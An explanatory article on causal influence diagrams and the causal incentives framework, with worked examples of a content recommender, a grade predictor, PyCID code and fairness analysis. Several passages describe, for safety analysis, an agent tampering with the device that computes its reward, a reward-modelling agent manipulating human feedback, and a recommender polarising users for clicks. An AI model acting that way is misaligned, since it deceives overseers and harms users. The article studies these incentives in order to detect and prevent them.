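# Causal Influence Diagrams and the Causal Incentives Framework

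## What causal influence diagrams are and where they came from

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision. One node stands for the choice, others for the things that affect the choice or follow from it, and at least one for the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximise. Arrows stand for causal influence. Decision analysts have drawn similar diagrams since the 1970s to help people choose well. Since 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere have drawn them for AI systems to work out what a capable optimiser will have reason to do, given its objective and environment.

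People constantly reason this way about each other. A chess player usually has reason to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot has reason to move to a safe altitude. The same is true of a chess program and an autopilot. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses these cases to show what such a prediction requires. It must assume that the player or program is "smart enough" to do what serves its goal, but it requires no knowledge of how either works inside. The prediction can therefore fail, as when a weak player misses the queen. It also requires a description of the surroundings, because the safe altitude differs between an aeroplane and a helicopter.

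The objective a designer can write down for an AI system often differs from what the designer wants. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), cites an agent that learned to play the racing game Coast Runners for points and kept collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses a university's grade predictor, which should not treat applicants differently by race or gender, and a recommender of online posts, which should not polarise its users to make their clicks more predictable. Analysing incentives lets a designer check the whole training set-up for such tendencies before a model has been trained.

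### A lecture as a causal model

Carey and colleagues illustrate their framework with the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Putting it online affects attendance, which affects test performance. It also affects test performance directly, for instance because students can replay the hard parts. With $L$ for "lecture online", $A$ for attendance and $T$ for test performance, the diagram has three arrows: $L \to A$, $A \to T$ and $L \to T$.

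This picture is a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to the same variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines the arrows in terms of outside intervention. Changing a variable from outside may change the variables downstream of it, but will not change those upstream. Forcing students into the lecture hall may change their marks, but it cannot change whether the lecture is online. The graph does not specify how large an effect is or whether it is an increase or a decrease.

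A structural causal model gives each variable in the graph a function that determines its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and one background variable of its own. These background variables, called exogenous variables, are independent of one another and contain all the randomness in the model. The definition comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work on causality underlies the framework.

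Some illustrative numbers, which are not the paper's, make this concrete for a single student. Let $L$ be 1 if the lecture is online, and let a coin toss $E_L$ settle it. Let $E_A$ be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, with low numbers for keen students. Let $E_T$ be luck on the day, worth five marks up or down with equal chance. Then:

- $A = 1$ (the student attends) if $L = 0$ or $E_A \le 6$, and otherwise $A = 0$;
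- $T = 50 + 20A + 10L + E_T$.

An intervention, written $do(L=1)$, replaces the function for $L$ with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. The value that $T$ takes in the altered model is called a potential response, written $T_{L=1}$. Here the average of $T_{L=1}$ is $50 + 20 \times 0.6 + 10 = 72$, and the average of $T_{L=0}$ is 70, so putting the lecture online raises the average by two marks.

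We can use the same model to split that gain into the effect through attendance and the direct effect of the recording. If the lecture stays offline but attendance takes the value it would have had with the lecture online, the average mark is $50 + 20 \times 0.6 = 62$. The drop in attendance therefore lowers the average mark by eight, and the recording directly raises it by ten. The mark in this hypothetical case is a nested potential response, written $T_{A_{L=1}}$, and the definition of what an agent will try to control depends on this kind of response.

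Intervening on a variable differs from observing it, and a joint probability table doesn't capture the difference. Carey gives the example of a sprinkler that runs half the time. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off, so seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 50% to 90%. Transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn leaves that probability at 50%, because it gives no information about the sprinkler.

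Structural causal models use exact functions because probabilities are enough for interventions but not for counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose that half of a class passes whether or not the lecture is online. The recording might make no difference to anyone, or it might help one half of the class pass and cause the other half to fail. Every experiment on the class would give the same result in both cases, but a student who passed would also have passed under the other arrangement only in the first case. A structural causal model must specify which case holds. Critics object, as Carey acknowledges, that quantities comparing two incompatible worlds rest on assumptions that no experiment could test. This objection also applies to the parts of the incentive theory that use such quantities.

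### Adding a decision-maker

So far a coin toss has settled whether the lecture goes online. Now let the lecturer choose, with the aim of raising marks. The variable $L$ becomes a decision $D$, and $T$ becomes a utility $U$. A CID is a causal graph whose nodes fall into three types:

- decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, which an agent sets;
- utility nodes, drawn as diamonds or octagons, whose sum the agent tries to maximise;
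- structure nodes (also called chance nodes), drawn as circles or rounded boxes, which make up the rest of the world.

In the 2021 definition, utility nodes have no arrows out of them. An arrow into a decision is an information link, usually dashed or dotted, which shows what the agent observes when it decides. In a longer version of the lecture example, the number of graduate students in the class and the number of students who fall ill both affect attendance. The lecturer knows how many graduate students there are, so that node has an information link to the decision. The number who fall ill has no such link, because nobody can know it in advance. The lecturer has also just read the reviews of a recent paper, so the reviews node has an information link to the decision, though it affects nothing else.

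The diagram is only a graph, and adding the functions to it gives a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"). As Everitt and colleagues define it, a SCIM, written $\mathcal{M}$, has four parts: the CID itself ($\mathcal{G}$), one exogenous variable for each node (together called $\mathcal{E}$), a function for every node except the decisions (together called $F$), and the probabilities of the exogenous variables' values ($P$). The agent's task is to supply the functions for the decisions.

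That missing function is the policy:

$$\pi : \mathrm{dom}(\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{\mathcal{E}^D\}) \to \mathrm{dom}(D)$$

A policy takes what the agent observes, $\mathbf{Pa}^D$, and a private source of randomness, $\mathcal{E}^D$, and returns one of the available decisions. Once a policy is in place, the SCIM is an ordinary structural causal model, so everything above about interventions and counterfactuals applies to it. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes, and there may be more than one.

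Suppose that half of all classes are for graduates, who attend an online lecture if $E_A \le 9$, and half are for undergraduates, who attend only if $E_A \le 3$. Going online then gives graduates an average mark of 78 and undergraduates 66, while either group averages 70 with the lecture offline. The optimal policy is to go online only for graduates, which gives an overall average of 74. A lecturer who could not tell which class was coming would do best by always going online, which averages 72, so the value of the information is two marks.

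All of this concerns a single decision, as do the definitions in the 2021 paper. Everitt and colleagues point out that one decision node is still enough to model supervised learning, where a system predicts labels from examples. It can also model an agent that acts over many steps, if the decision is the agent's choice of its whole policy at the start.

Carey arranges the various models by the hardest kind of question that each can answer:

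| Kind of question | Example | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The grass is healthy. Is the sprinkler on? | Bayesian network | Influence diagram |
| Intervention | Someone transplants healthy grass. Is the sprinkler on? | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram with probabilities |
| Counterfactual | The grass is healthy. Would it be, had the sprinkler been off? | Structural causal model | SCIM |

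### Reading independence off the graph

Much of the framework's appeal is that some conclusions can be drawn from the graph alone. D-separation does this by testing whether learning the value of one variable could give new information about another, given what is already known. The test considers every path between the two variables, regardless of the direction of the arrows, and examines each set of three consecutive nodes along it.

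In a chain, influence passes through a middle node. The 2019 paper uses the example of a fitness tracker, in which physical activity determines a step count, and the step count determines an estimate of walking distance. The distance estimate provides some information about activity, but none beyond what the step count provides, so knowing the step count blocks the path.

In a fork, the middle node is a common cause of the other two. For example, physical activity affects both the step count and the user's fitness, so the step count is a useful clue to fitness. But if we already know how active the user is, the step count adds no information about fitness. Here too, knowing the middle node blocks the path.

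A collider, where two arrows meet, works the opposite way. The path through it is blocked until we know about the collider or one of its effects. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once we know the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The same is true if we only know about an effect of the alarm, such as a call from the security company.

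Two variables are d-separated if what is known blocks every path between them. They are then independent whatever the functions and probabilities are. For example, the lecturer's paper reviews are connected to the test marks only through the decision itself, so an optimal lecturer can ignore them. If a path stays open, at least one choice of probabilities makes the variables dependent, but they may still be independent in the actual system. Similarly, the incentive tests can rule out an incentive from the graph alone, but can't confirm that one exists. A diagram "admits" an incentive when its graph shows that the incentive is possible.

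### From decision aid to prediction

Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams to help people make decisions. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall the awkward handling of decision trees that it replaced. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, dates it to the late 1970s and stresses its value for communication, since analysts could leave the bookkeeping to computers while clients without training could follow the diagram and argue about it. The original manuscript circulated as a 1981 technical report that was hard to find until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005.

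The diagrams caught on less well in research on automated reasoning. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives*, blames the lack of a formal basis for such things as encoding independence and computing answers efficiently. Bayesian networks, which researchers defined by those features from the start, replaced them. Ordinary influence diagrams also don't fully represent causation. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, observed that an ordinary influence diagram represents conditional independence and may lack an arrow from a cause to its effect. It is still adequate for making decisions because it captures the effects of the decision, but it doesn't define the result of intervening anywhere else.

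Several people worked on closing that gap. Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, proposed a "canonical form" of influence diagram that represents causes accurately. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined influence diagrams with Pearl-style functions and called the result a functional influence diagram. The SCIM is essentially this model under a new name. The later papers differ slightly on how much of it came from Dawid. The 2020 paper describes a SCIM as his model with utility nodes added, while the 2021 paper credits him with the utility nodes as well.

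In 2019, researchers began using influence diagrams to predict a decision-maker's behavior rather than to advise the decision-maker. Carey remembers discussions that year with Tom Everitt of DeepMind, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, about whether Pearl's causal models might help with problems in AI safety. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues published a paper the same year on which parts of its environment an agent could have an incentive to observe, and which to control. The 2021 paper describes the change in use with the words "we invert the perspective". The mathematics of optimal choice is the same for both uses, but prediction also requires the assumption that the trained system comes close to the optimal policy.

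Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it has no means of doing so. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that this overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour, and proposed definitions limited to what the agent can respond to or affect. The 2021 paper merged the two lines of work, and the Causal Incentives research group's website lists both earlier papers as superseded by it.

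Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. According to an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the group also included other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. One of its first four papers was the 2021 paper on incentives. The other three covered learning agents whose actions a user overrides, diagrams containing several agents, and agents that tamper with their own reward.

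## Drawing the diagram of an AI system

Analysts usually draw the diagram by hand from what they know of the system, and any mistake in it carries through to their conclusions. A good example to work through is the system for recommending online posts that Everitt and colleagues discuss in *Agent Incentives*. Its designers want it to get clicks, but not by polarising the user.

### Five steps for a content recommender

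1. Name the decision. Here it is the choice of posts, $P$. Everything else in the diagram, including the user's clicking, follows a fixed rule. (A user who avoids clicking on some topics to keep them out of the feed is making decisions too, and needs a diagram with two agents.)
2. Draw what the system observes when it decides. The recommender has no access to the user's original opinions, $O$, but it does have a model of them, $M$. This gives an arrow $O \to M$ and an information link $M \to P$.
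3. Add the variables that the decision can change. Posts can shift a user's opinions, and where the user ends up also depends on where they started. The influenced opinions, $I$, therefore have arrows from both $P$ and $O$. Clicks, $C$, depend on the posts and on the opinions the user holds by then, which gives $P \to C$ and $I \to C$.
4. Mark as utility whatever training in fact optimises. For this recommender that is clicks. The designers may hope for well-informed users, but a diagram with that hope in the utility node would describe a different system.
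5. Check every pair of variables that has no arrow between them.

The last step needs the most care. Five variables make ten pairs, and the recommender's diagram has six arrows, so it makes four claims that one variable has no direct effect on another. Each could be false on a real website:

| Missing arrow | What its absence claims | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| $O \to P$ | The recommender learns about opinions only through its model | It also reads the user's messages |
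| $O \to C$ | Old opinions affect clicks only through the posts and the user's present opinions | The user still clicks on old topics out of habit |
| $M \to I$ | The model affects opinions only through the posts | The site shows users the profile it has built of them |
| $M \to C$ | The model affects clicks only through the posts and what they do to opinions | The site also uses the model to time its notifications |

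Leaving out an arrow makes a stronger claim than drawing one. Drawing $P \to I$ allows posts to affect opinions by any amount, including none, whereas leaving it out asserts that no post affects any user's opinions. An unnecessary arrow between two ordinary variables may make the graph admit an incentive that the system lacks, while omitting a real arrow may make it rule out an incentive that the system has.

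Unlike other superfluous links, a superfluous information link can also hide the system's reliance on another variable. Suppose the analyst wrongly draws a link from original opinions to posts. The model contains no information about opinions beyond the opinions themselves, so the graph would imply that the recommender can ignore its model, when in fact the model is its only source of information about those opinions.

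*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) gives a test for whether an arrow belongs. One variable directly causes another, relative to a chosen set of variables, if changing the first changes the second while all the others stay fixed. For example, if a lively headline replaced a dull one while the user's opinions stayed fixed, clicks would probably change, so the arrow $P \to C$ stays. The answer depends on the chosen set, so if the analyst added a node for how eye-catching a post is, the direct arrow might no longer be needed.

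The diagram also has to include any cause that two variables share, because a structural causal influence model (SCIM) gives each variable its own independent source of randomness. For example, an election campaign that affects both users' beliefs and the time they spend clicking needs its own node, with arrows to both.

### Time, detail and training

These rules still leave the analyst some freedom. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) require a directed path from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second. Several diagrams of the same system can meet that requirement.

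Whoever draws the diagram must choose how to treat time. In the five-node version, the recommender's single decision stands for a whole series of posts. A day-by-day diagram would have separate nodes for each day's posts, opinions and clicks, with an arrow from one day's opinions to the next day's. It could also show that the recommender observes Monday's clicks before it chooses Tuesday's posts, which the five-node version leaves out. But the graph tests in the 2021 paper apply only to diagrams with a single decision. Treating all the days as one choice of policy meets that requirement but hides what happens between them.

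In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) extend SCIMs to recurring decisions. They build a long process from smaller models that share a variable. In their simplest example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods, and the savings left after the first period are the shared variable. Their models can also represent an agent with limited memory, or one whose patience varies over time. They intend the models mostly for economic simulation and system design.

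Another choice is how finely to divide the variables. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has one node for the state of the world at each step and a reward function that never changes. In reality, a physical device computes the reward, and the agent may be able to alter that device. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues therefore split the state into two nodes, one for the reward function's current setting and one for everything else. The new diagram has a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward. The coarser diagram hides this path inside a single node, though it isn't wrong. An analyst worried about some part of the world should give it its own node, as the recommender's diagram does for opinions.

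The analyst also has to decide whether to draw training or deployment. For example, a system might learn to predict share prices from historical records. Its answers can't affect recorded prices, so the training diagram has no arrow from answer to price. After deployment, traders may act on the answers and change the price, so a deployment diagram would include that arrow. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless draw the training diagram in such a case, because they expect the system to keep acting as if its answers had no effect on the price.

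The arrow does belong in the diagram if developers train the system on prices recorded after traders have seen its predictions. The system could then score well by predicting that a company's shares will be worthless within a week. If enough people trusted the prediction, it might bankrupt the company and so come true.

Many deployed systems receive no reward, because their developers have stopped training them. The 2019 comparison calls the utility of such a system "a kind of fiction" that is still useful for predicting what it does. That usefulness depends on the system behaving as though it were still maximising its training reward, and the diagram can't establish whether it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) usually counts the training process as part of the agent, since a frozen policy no longer adapts when its actions start to have different effects.

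### Three ways to give an agent its goal

The 2019 comparison used this kind of diagram to represent the main proposals for building safe, highly capable AI. The aim was to make the proposals comparable, since each came with its own concepts and assumptions. Two of them address the same problem, that people find it hard to write down a reward function for what they want.

In reward modelling, developers train a model on human feedback, such as preferences between two pieces of behaviour, and the model's output becomes the agent's reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an agent act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. The agent has to infer it from the human's actions.

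All three diagrams share a skeleton. At step $i$ the agent observes the state $S_i$ and takes an action $A_i$. State and action together affect the next state, $S_{i+1}$, and the state affects the reward, $R_i$. The diagrams differ in what else affects the reward:

| | Reinforcement learning | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the reward, besides the state | A fixed reward function | Earlier human feedback | The human's preferences |
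| Path from preferences to reward | None drawn | Preferences → feedback → reward | Preferences → reward |
| What the human's input affects | No human in the diagram | Later rewards | The next state |
| Whether the agent sees its reward | Yes, if it has to learn the reward function | Yes | Never |

Everitt and colleagues single out the path from preferences to reward as a key difference between reward modelling and CIRL. In reward modelling, this path runs through the feedback, which also depends on the agent's earlier actions. The diagram therefore also has a path from an early action through the feedback to a later reward. An agent could gain reward by changing the feedback, whether or not this helps the human. In CIRL, no arrow leads into the human's preferences, so the agent cannot change the standard for what counts as a good action.

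This favours CIRL in theory, but the fourth step of the procedure applies here too. The CIRL diagram is accurate only for an agent that maximises a reward it never receives. If developers tried to build such an agent but trained it on measured human approval, the result would be much closer to the reward-modelling diagram.

The reward-modelling diagram also shows which variables an analyst can leave out. It has no node for the reward model, because an arrow from feedback to reward already represents the model's effect. It must include the human's preferences, even though nobody observes them directly, because they are a common cause of all the feedback. Without them, the diagram would not account for the similarity between pieces of feedback.

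Some proposals fit the format less well, such as Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of narrow systems that use each other's outputs. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues could draw each service as an agent, but they concede that the whole system does not naturally fit an agent-centred view. Researchers still use the diagrams to state safety problems precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

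### Entering the diagram in PyCID

Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, present a Python library that carries out the analysis once someone has drawn the graph. The user enters a list of arrows and says which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. The library treats every other node as a chance node. The recommender takes a few lines:

```python
import pycid

recommender = pycid.CID(
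    [("Original", "Model"), ("Original", "Influenced"),
     ("Model", "Posts"), ("Posts", "Influenced"),
     ("Posts", "Clicks"), ("Influenced", "Clicks")],
    decisions=["Posts"], utilities=["Clicks"])

pycid.admits_ici_list(recommender, "Posts")
```

The last line finds the variables that the recommender might have reason to control as a means to more clicks. These include the user's influenced opinions, which the designers worry about, as well as the clicks and, trivially, the posts. PyCID needs no probabilities for this, and it can test the graph in the same way for variables that the agent might benefit from observing or might respond to.

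If the user also enters the possible decisions and a probability distribution for every other node, PyCID can compute an optimal policy, its expected utility and the effect of an intervention. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a university's model predicts whether an applicant will do well. The application is good or bad with equal probability, and the model scores 1 if its prediction matches the application's quality and 0 otherwise. PyCID returns the policy of predicting success for good applications and failure for bad ones, which has an expected utility of 1. For diagrams with several agents, PyCID searches for Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. It can also generate random diagrams, which helps researchers look for counterexamples to conjectures.

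The 2021 version could test for incentives only in diagrams with one decision. It also worked with probabilities rather than the exact functions of a SCIM, so it could not measure incentives that depend on counterfactuals. Fox and colleagues listed removing both limits as likely extensions. According to the Causal Incentives project's package page, *PyCID*, which describes version 0.8.2, the incentive methods still work only on single-decision diagrams, and newer versions break some older code, including the way the 2021 paper's examples specify probabilities. Development seems to have stopped. The latest of the 14 releases came out in September 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *causalincentives/pycid*, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed no newer code in August 2025.

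### Errors that spoil the analysis

PyCID can't check whether the arrows are right. Designers can easily get some of them right because they know what inputs they give a system and how they compute its reward. Arrows that describe people, such as the one from posts to opinions, are much less certain.

An omitted path can mislead even experienced analysts. The 2021 paper proposes a redesigned recommender whose reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user. Its diagram has no path from influenced opinions to the reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train such a predictor on past user data. If users reacted differently to posts, the data would change, and so would the predictor and the policy the recommender learns from it. The recommender's behaviour therefore depends on how posts change opinions, which the diagram does not show.

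Kenton and colleagues suspect that the 2021 paper was describing a different kind of predictor, and the paper does warn that the prediction must be about the original user. But the same graph fits both kinds of predictor, so a designer can't tell from the graph alone which one is safe. Kenton and colleagues propose experiments to find the decision and utility nodes, so that an analyst doesn't have to rely on intuition.

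Graphs that change over time cause a different problem. Suppose the site updates its model of the user after every click. Posts then affect clicks, clicks affect the model, and the model affects the next posts. A CID can't contain a loop, so the analyst has to draw a separate copy of each variable for each round. This works if every round has the same arrows, but it works poorly if the arrows change, for instance because the site gives the recommender access to new data halfway through, or because an agent modifies itself until it no longer pursues a goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change in this way.

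Some variables are also hard to define. Kenton and colleagues note that a causal model assumes a specified procedure for measuring and setting each variable. Clicks easily meet this requirement, but it isn't clear what it would mean to set a user's opinions while leaving everything else about the user unchanged. The test for a direct arrow therefore has no definite answer in that case.

An analyst could define opinions as the answers to a fixed questionnaire. But if posts make the user angrier in a way the questionnaire doesn't cover, and angry users click more, that effect becomes part of the direct arrow from posts to clicks. An analysis of the "opinions" node would then miss a kind of manipulation the designers wanted to find.

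## Working out what an agent will use and respond to

An analyst who has drawn a diagram can use it to work out which variables the system has reason to rely on. A good example is the university's grade predictor from Everitt and colleagues, which should not discriminate by race or gender. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these things. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction, so the diagram contains

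$$\text{race} \to \text{school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{prediction}$$

together with information links from school and gender to the prediction.

The numbers in this example do not come from the paper. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. In group A, 80% of applicants attended a good school, and in group B, 20% did. Of those from good schools, 90% go on to pass, compared with 30% of those from other schools. The model predicts "pass" or "fail" and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong.

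### Which variables are worth observing

The best policy is to predict a pass for applicants from good schools and a fail for the rest. This is right 90% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second, so the accuracy is 0.8. Without access to the school, the model can do no better than predict a pass for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. An observation is material if removing its information link lowers the best expected utility that any policy can attain:

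$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$$

Here $\mathcal{V}^*$ is the best expected utility, and $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ is the model without the link from $X$ to the decision. School is material in the example, but gender is not.

Value of information extends the idea to variables that the system doesn't observe. It is how much the best attainable utility would rise if an information link were added from the variable to the decision. The variable can't be downstream of the decision, because the new link would then create a loop. Race has no value of information while the model can observe the school, since race affects grades only through the school. If the university hides the school from the model, race becomes useful. Group A passes 78% of the time and group B 42%, so a model that observed race would predict a pass for A and a fail for B. It would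 be right 68% of the time instead of 60%, which gives race a value of information of 0.08.

These calculations require probabilities, but the graph test does not:

1. If $X$ has no information link to the decision, add one.
2. Mark the utility nodes downstream of the decision.
3. Treat the decision and all of its other observations as known.
4. Look for a path from $X$ to a marked utility node that the known variables leave open, using the rules of d-separation.

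If there is no such path, $X$ is a nonrequisite observation. In symbols,

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

where $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of marked utility nodes. Such a variable has no value of information in any model with that graph. If there is an open path, $X$ is requisite and the graph admits value of information for it.

In the example, one path runs from gender through the prediction to accuracy, and knowing the prediction blocks it. Another runs from gender through the prediction to the school. The prediction is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but knowing the school blocks the path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. School is requisite because its path to accuracy through education and grade is open.

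This test is sound, meaning that when it rules something out, no model with that graph has it. It is also complete, meaning that when it doesn't rule something out, at least one model with that graph has it, so no test that uses only the graph could correctly rule out more.

Decision analysts already knew that the test was sound. Completeness is harder to prove, because a variable can provide information about the utility without improving the decision. For example, suppose 60% of applicants from the weaker schools pass, instead of 30%. The school still affects an applicant's chances, but the best policy is to predict a pass for everyone, so observing the school doesn't improve the predictions. A 1999 attempt at the proof overlooked this. Everitt and colleagues gave what they describe as the first correct proof for diagrams with one decision, which researchers at Columbia University found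 independently.

### Which variables change the decision

A system can respond to a variable that it never observes. The grade predictor has no access to race, but an applicant of another race might have attended a different school and so received a different prediction. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some intervention $do(X=x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, the decision changes:

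$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. This can be desirable, for example when the variable is a command to shut down.

To test for a response incentive, the analyst first runs the test above on every variable that already has an information link, then erases the links from the nonrequisite ones, which gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. The graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction still has a directed path from $X$ to the decision.

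In the grade predictor's diagram, the analyst erases the link from gender and keeps the link from school. The path from race to school to prediction survives, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. If the university hides the school, no path to the prediction remains. The illustrative model gives these results:

| | Value of information, school visible | Response incentive, school visible | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
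|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 | No |
| Race | 0 | Yes | 0.08 | No |
| Gender | 0 | No | 0 | No |

In the first design, race has a response incentive but no value of information, while in the second it has value of information but no response incentive. An analyst who checked only whether the model would benefit from learning an applicant's race would approve the first design, even though the model's predictions depend on race.

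The proof that the test is sound starts from any optimal policy. If the policy uses a nonrequisite observation, such as gender, we can replace that policy with one that treats every applicant as having the same gender. The new policy is just as accurate, because gender provides no information about the grade once the school is known. So some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to the decision, changing $X$ can't affect anything this policy uses, so at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to $X$.

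Other optimal policies may still respond. If exactly half of the applicants from weaker schools passed, a model could predict by gender within that group and lose no accuracy. Without a response incentive, good performance doesn't require a response, but a trained model may respond anyway.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model that has the incentive. In a simple case, a hidden coin $S$ is $1$ or $-1$, and $X$ is normally $1$. The agent observes $W = X \cdot S$, chooses $D$ from $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and receives the utility $S \cdot D$. Copying $W$ gives $D = S$ and a utility of 1 every time. If an intervention sets $X$ to 0, $W$ is 0 however the coin lands, so the decision can't track the coin, and the average of $S \cdot D$ is 0 under every policy. That average would still be 1 if the decision had stayed the same in every case, so every optimal policy must respond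 to $X$.

Longer paths with colliders need more coins. Each extra observation reveals only whether two neighbouring coins match, so the agent has to multiply $W$ by all these observations to recover the coin that determines its utility.

### Counterfactual fairness

A decision is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as race, if changing a person's attribute would not have changed the probability of any decision about them. Formally, for every decision $d$ and every pair of attribute values $a$ and $a'$,

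$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the system observed about the person.

To apply this to the grade predictor, we need to specify what would have happened to each applicant in the other group. Suppose each applicant draws a whole number from 1 to 10 with equal probability. Those in group A attend a good school if they draw 8 or less, and those in group B if they draw 2 or less. The model predicts a pass for every group A applicant from a good school. Only a quarter of these applicants drew 1 or 2 and would also have attended a good school in group B. Their probability of a predicted pass would therefore fall from 1 to 0.25 if they had been in group B, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

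Under this rule, 60% of all applicants would get a different prediction if their race were different. Other rules with the same probabilities could raise that share to 100%, but none could bring it below 60%, so the response incentive doesn't depend on which of these rules is used.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. The two definitions are very similar, but fairness compares probabilities, whereas a response is a change in a particular case. A policy that chooses at random could change its decision in particular cases while keeping the probabilities the same. The proof handles this by turning any fair optimal policy into a deterministic optimal policy that doesn't respond to the attribute.

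An earlier graph test, from Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, rules out counterfactual unfairness only if no path of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision. Both race and gender fail that test in the first design. The response incentive test distinguishes them, because the goal of accurate prediction creates an incentive to be unfair by race but not by gender.

Hiding the school removes this reason but lowers accuracy by 20 points in the example. The redesign is also fragile, because race now has value of information. If the university later added an input that correlates with race, such as a postcode, an optimal model might use it as a substitute.

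### Unfair predictions from fair labels

Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals, but a system can also widen a gap between groups. In the illustrative cohort, 78% of group A and 42% of group B pass, a gap of 36 points. The model that observes the school predicts that 80% of group A and 20% of group B will pass, a gap of 60 points.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this increase introduced total variation. They define it as

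$$\mathrm{ITV} = |\mathrm{ATV}(\hat{Y})| - |\mathrm{ATV}(Y)|$$

where $\mathrm{ATV}$ is the difference between two groups' averages, $Y$ is the true outcome (the label in the training data) and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction. In one of their examples, a model predicts the result of a hiring test from an applicant's degree. Of the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and for women the figures are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A model that must predict pass or fail does best by passing all the mathematicians and failing all the statisticians, which produces a gap of 60 points.

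The scoring rule causes this jump. Under squared error, the best prediction is the expected outcome, so the model outputs 0.51 or 0.49 and the gap stays at 1.2 points. But if an employer then accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, the large gap returns.

Changing the scoring rule isn't always enough. In a second example, men and women have the same musical aptitude and pass a final test equally often, so the labels are fair. The model's only input is the result of a first test, which all high-aptitude men pass but 10% of high-aptitude women fail. Even under squared error, its average prediction is about four points lower for women. A low score could reflect either low aptitude or the test's bias, and the applicant's gender would help distinguish the two.

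Ashurst and colleagues prove that under squared error and similar scoring rules, a graph can create an incentive to widen the gap only if the attribute is missing from the model's inputs and the graph admits value of information for it. Letting the model observe the attribute therefore removes the incentive. This contradicts the common view that a model is fairer without access to gender or race.

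This remedy leaves some individuals worse off. In the music example, the model's output falls from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed the first test and rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed it. The remedy also doesn't make the model counterfactually fair. A woman of high aptitude who failed the first test gets 0.14, but as a man she would have passed it and received 0.907. A designer therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters before using the diagram to choose the model's inputs.

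A smaller gap between groups can also hide a new problem. Suppose reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model that is given only the degree learns to score maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4, because 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the model penalises statistics, which the reviewers did not. An auditor who regarded the degree as a fair criterion could miss this.

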